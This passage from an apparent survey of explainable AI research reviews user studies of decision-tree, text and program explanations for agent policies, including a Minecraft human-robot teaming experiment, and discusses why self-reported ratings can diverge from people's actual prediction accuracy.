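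Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. After that, they answered the same questions again with the explanation in view. They also rated their confidence each time, on a scale that the researchers converted to values from 0.2 to 1. The main score was:

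Score = Σ (confidence × result) after − Σ (confidence × result) before

A correct prediction counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and each is multiplied by the person's confidence in it. Suppose that before seeing the explanation, someone gets two predictions right at a confidence of 0.6 and two wrong at 0.8, for a total of −0.4. With the explanation, they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.0. Their score is the difference between the two totals, 2.4.

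People score higher under this formula when they know which of their answers are right, but this can make an explanation look more informative than it was. If the same person had given the same four answers but been fully confident in the correct ones and not at all confident in the wrong ones, the score would have been 2.0. The number of correct answers, which would not have changed, is therefore an important check.

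The tree did best by that measure. People who saw it made about 1.3 more correct predictions out of four than people who saw the simplified text (p < .001), and about 1.1 more than those who saw the original paragraph (p < .01). On the confidence-weighted score, people who saw the tree and people who saw the program both did significantly better than those who saw the simplified text.

People rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although it had helped them less. They found the tree about as easy to use as the text, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the text's higher rating. Each person saw only one format, so nobody compared the formats directly, and the ratings might have been different if people had tried both the tree and the text.

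The text did worse than the tree, but the gap was smaller among people with little computer science experience. One participant wrote that the program made them "second guess" their initial choice. The car crashed in half of the introductory videos. Seeing a crash worsened people's attitude toward the car but did not affect how well they predicted its actions.

Everyone repeated the same four clips, so practice cannot account for the differences between formats. But people had the explanation in front of them, so the study shows that a tree is easier to look things up in, not that it is easier to remember. A reader can follow one path through a tree and ignore the rest, but has to search a paragraph. This advantage would presumably shrink if the policy were too large to fit on a page.

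### Explanations while people are working

A person watching a clip can give an explanation their full attention. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested explanations both on people who were watching and on people who were busy. A person and a robot worked together on an 89-object house in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. The robot could collect materials and craft some parts, but only the person could build.

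The researchers compared three displays. One had no explanation, one had a short phrase giving the robot's current status, and one showed the decision trees that determined its behavior, with the active branches highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game, hid the screen and asked questions at three levels: what was happening, how the robot was making its decisions, and what it would do next or under changed conditions. The explanations made no significant difference to people's answers about what was happening. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand the robot's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions.

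Based on this evidence, a designer would choose the trees. In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot once with each display, in random order. The experiment measured how long each team took.

The researchers divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation. The decision trees gave them no such benefit, and they were significantly slower with the trees than with the phrase. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about what they were doing than when it covered only the robot's own actions.

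The trees improved predictions in one experiment but did not make teams faster in the other. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good enough idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. Novices had more to learn but could take in only a short phrase while playing.

Participants nevertheless rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. They believed they were playing with three different robots, but all three ran the same program. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, even though the explanations had slowed the experts down.

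The groups were small, and the researchers divided them only after noticing two clusters in the solo building times. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand, and the car's policy in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study also came from a person rather than from RL. Both policies were small enough to display in full, which is rarely true of a trained neural network.

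A study outside RL found a similar gap between predicting an AI and working with one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. It explained its answers with either pictures of similar meals or a list of ingredients. When 183 people predicted the AI's answers, they were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but they trusted and preferred the pictures.

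Another 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredients and trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with pictures and only 48% with ingredients. The prediction task had therefore failed to show an important difference in accuracy, and people in the second task preferred the explanation that left them more likely to be misled by the AI's errors.

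Explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 68% to 74%. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting all its recommendations.

### What ratings leave out

People may say they understand an AI when they cannot predict it well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often explanations were correct and then had people predict an AI's output. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With explanations that were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were much worse. The five ratings participants gave correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most). Adding more such ratings to a questionnaire therefore does little to show whether people can predict the AI.

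An average trust rating, like the one in the Amidar study, doesn't show whether people trust an agent at the right times. Suppose one worker rates their trust in the warehouse robot at 5 on dry days and 1 on wet days, while another rates it 3 every day. Over equal numbers of dry and wet days, both average 3, but only the first worker knows when to use the robot.

Confidence ratings are useful when researchers compare them with people's answers, since an operator who knows when they are guessing can ask for help. Researchers can't tell from a high rating alone whether someone is well informed or badly misled.

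Ratings are still worth collecting because an explanation cannot help people who ignore it. If one explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 80% but only 30% of users read it, average accuracy will be 59%. A less informative explanation that raises accuracy only to 65%, but that 90% of users read, will give a higher average of 63.5%. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants ignored the text explanation altogether, preferring to rely on the video, and another called the program "functionally useless".

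Designers can also use ratings to find what to fix. Eight players tried the causal graphs by Zhang and colleagues. On average, they rated the global graph 4.50 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents, but only 3.75 for containing enough information. The researchers attributed the lower score partly to the graph not showing how strong each effect was.

Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest checking whether the two agree. If people do well with an explanation they dislike, a designer can try to make it more appealing. If they like one that doesn't help, improving its appearance could make them more confident in their mistakes.

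A stated intention to use an explanation is also weaker evidence than actual use. Researchers can measure use directly by making the explanation optional and recording who opens it. Oregon State's screen recordings came close to this by showing how little many people explored the Tug of War search trees.
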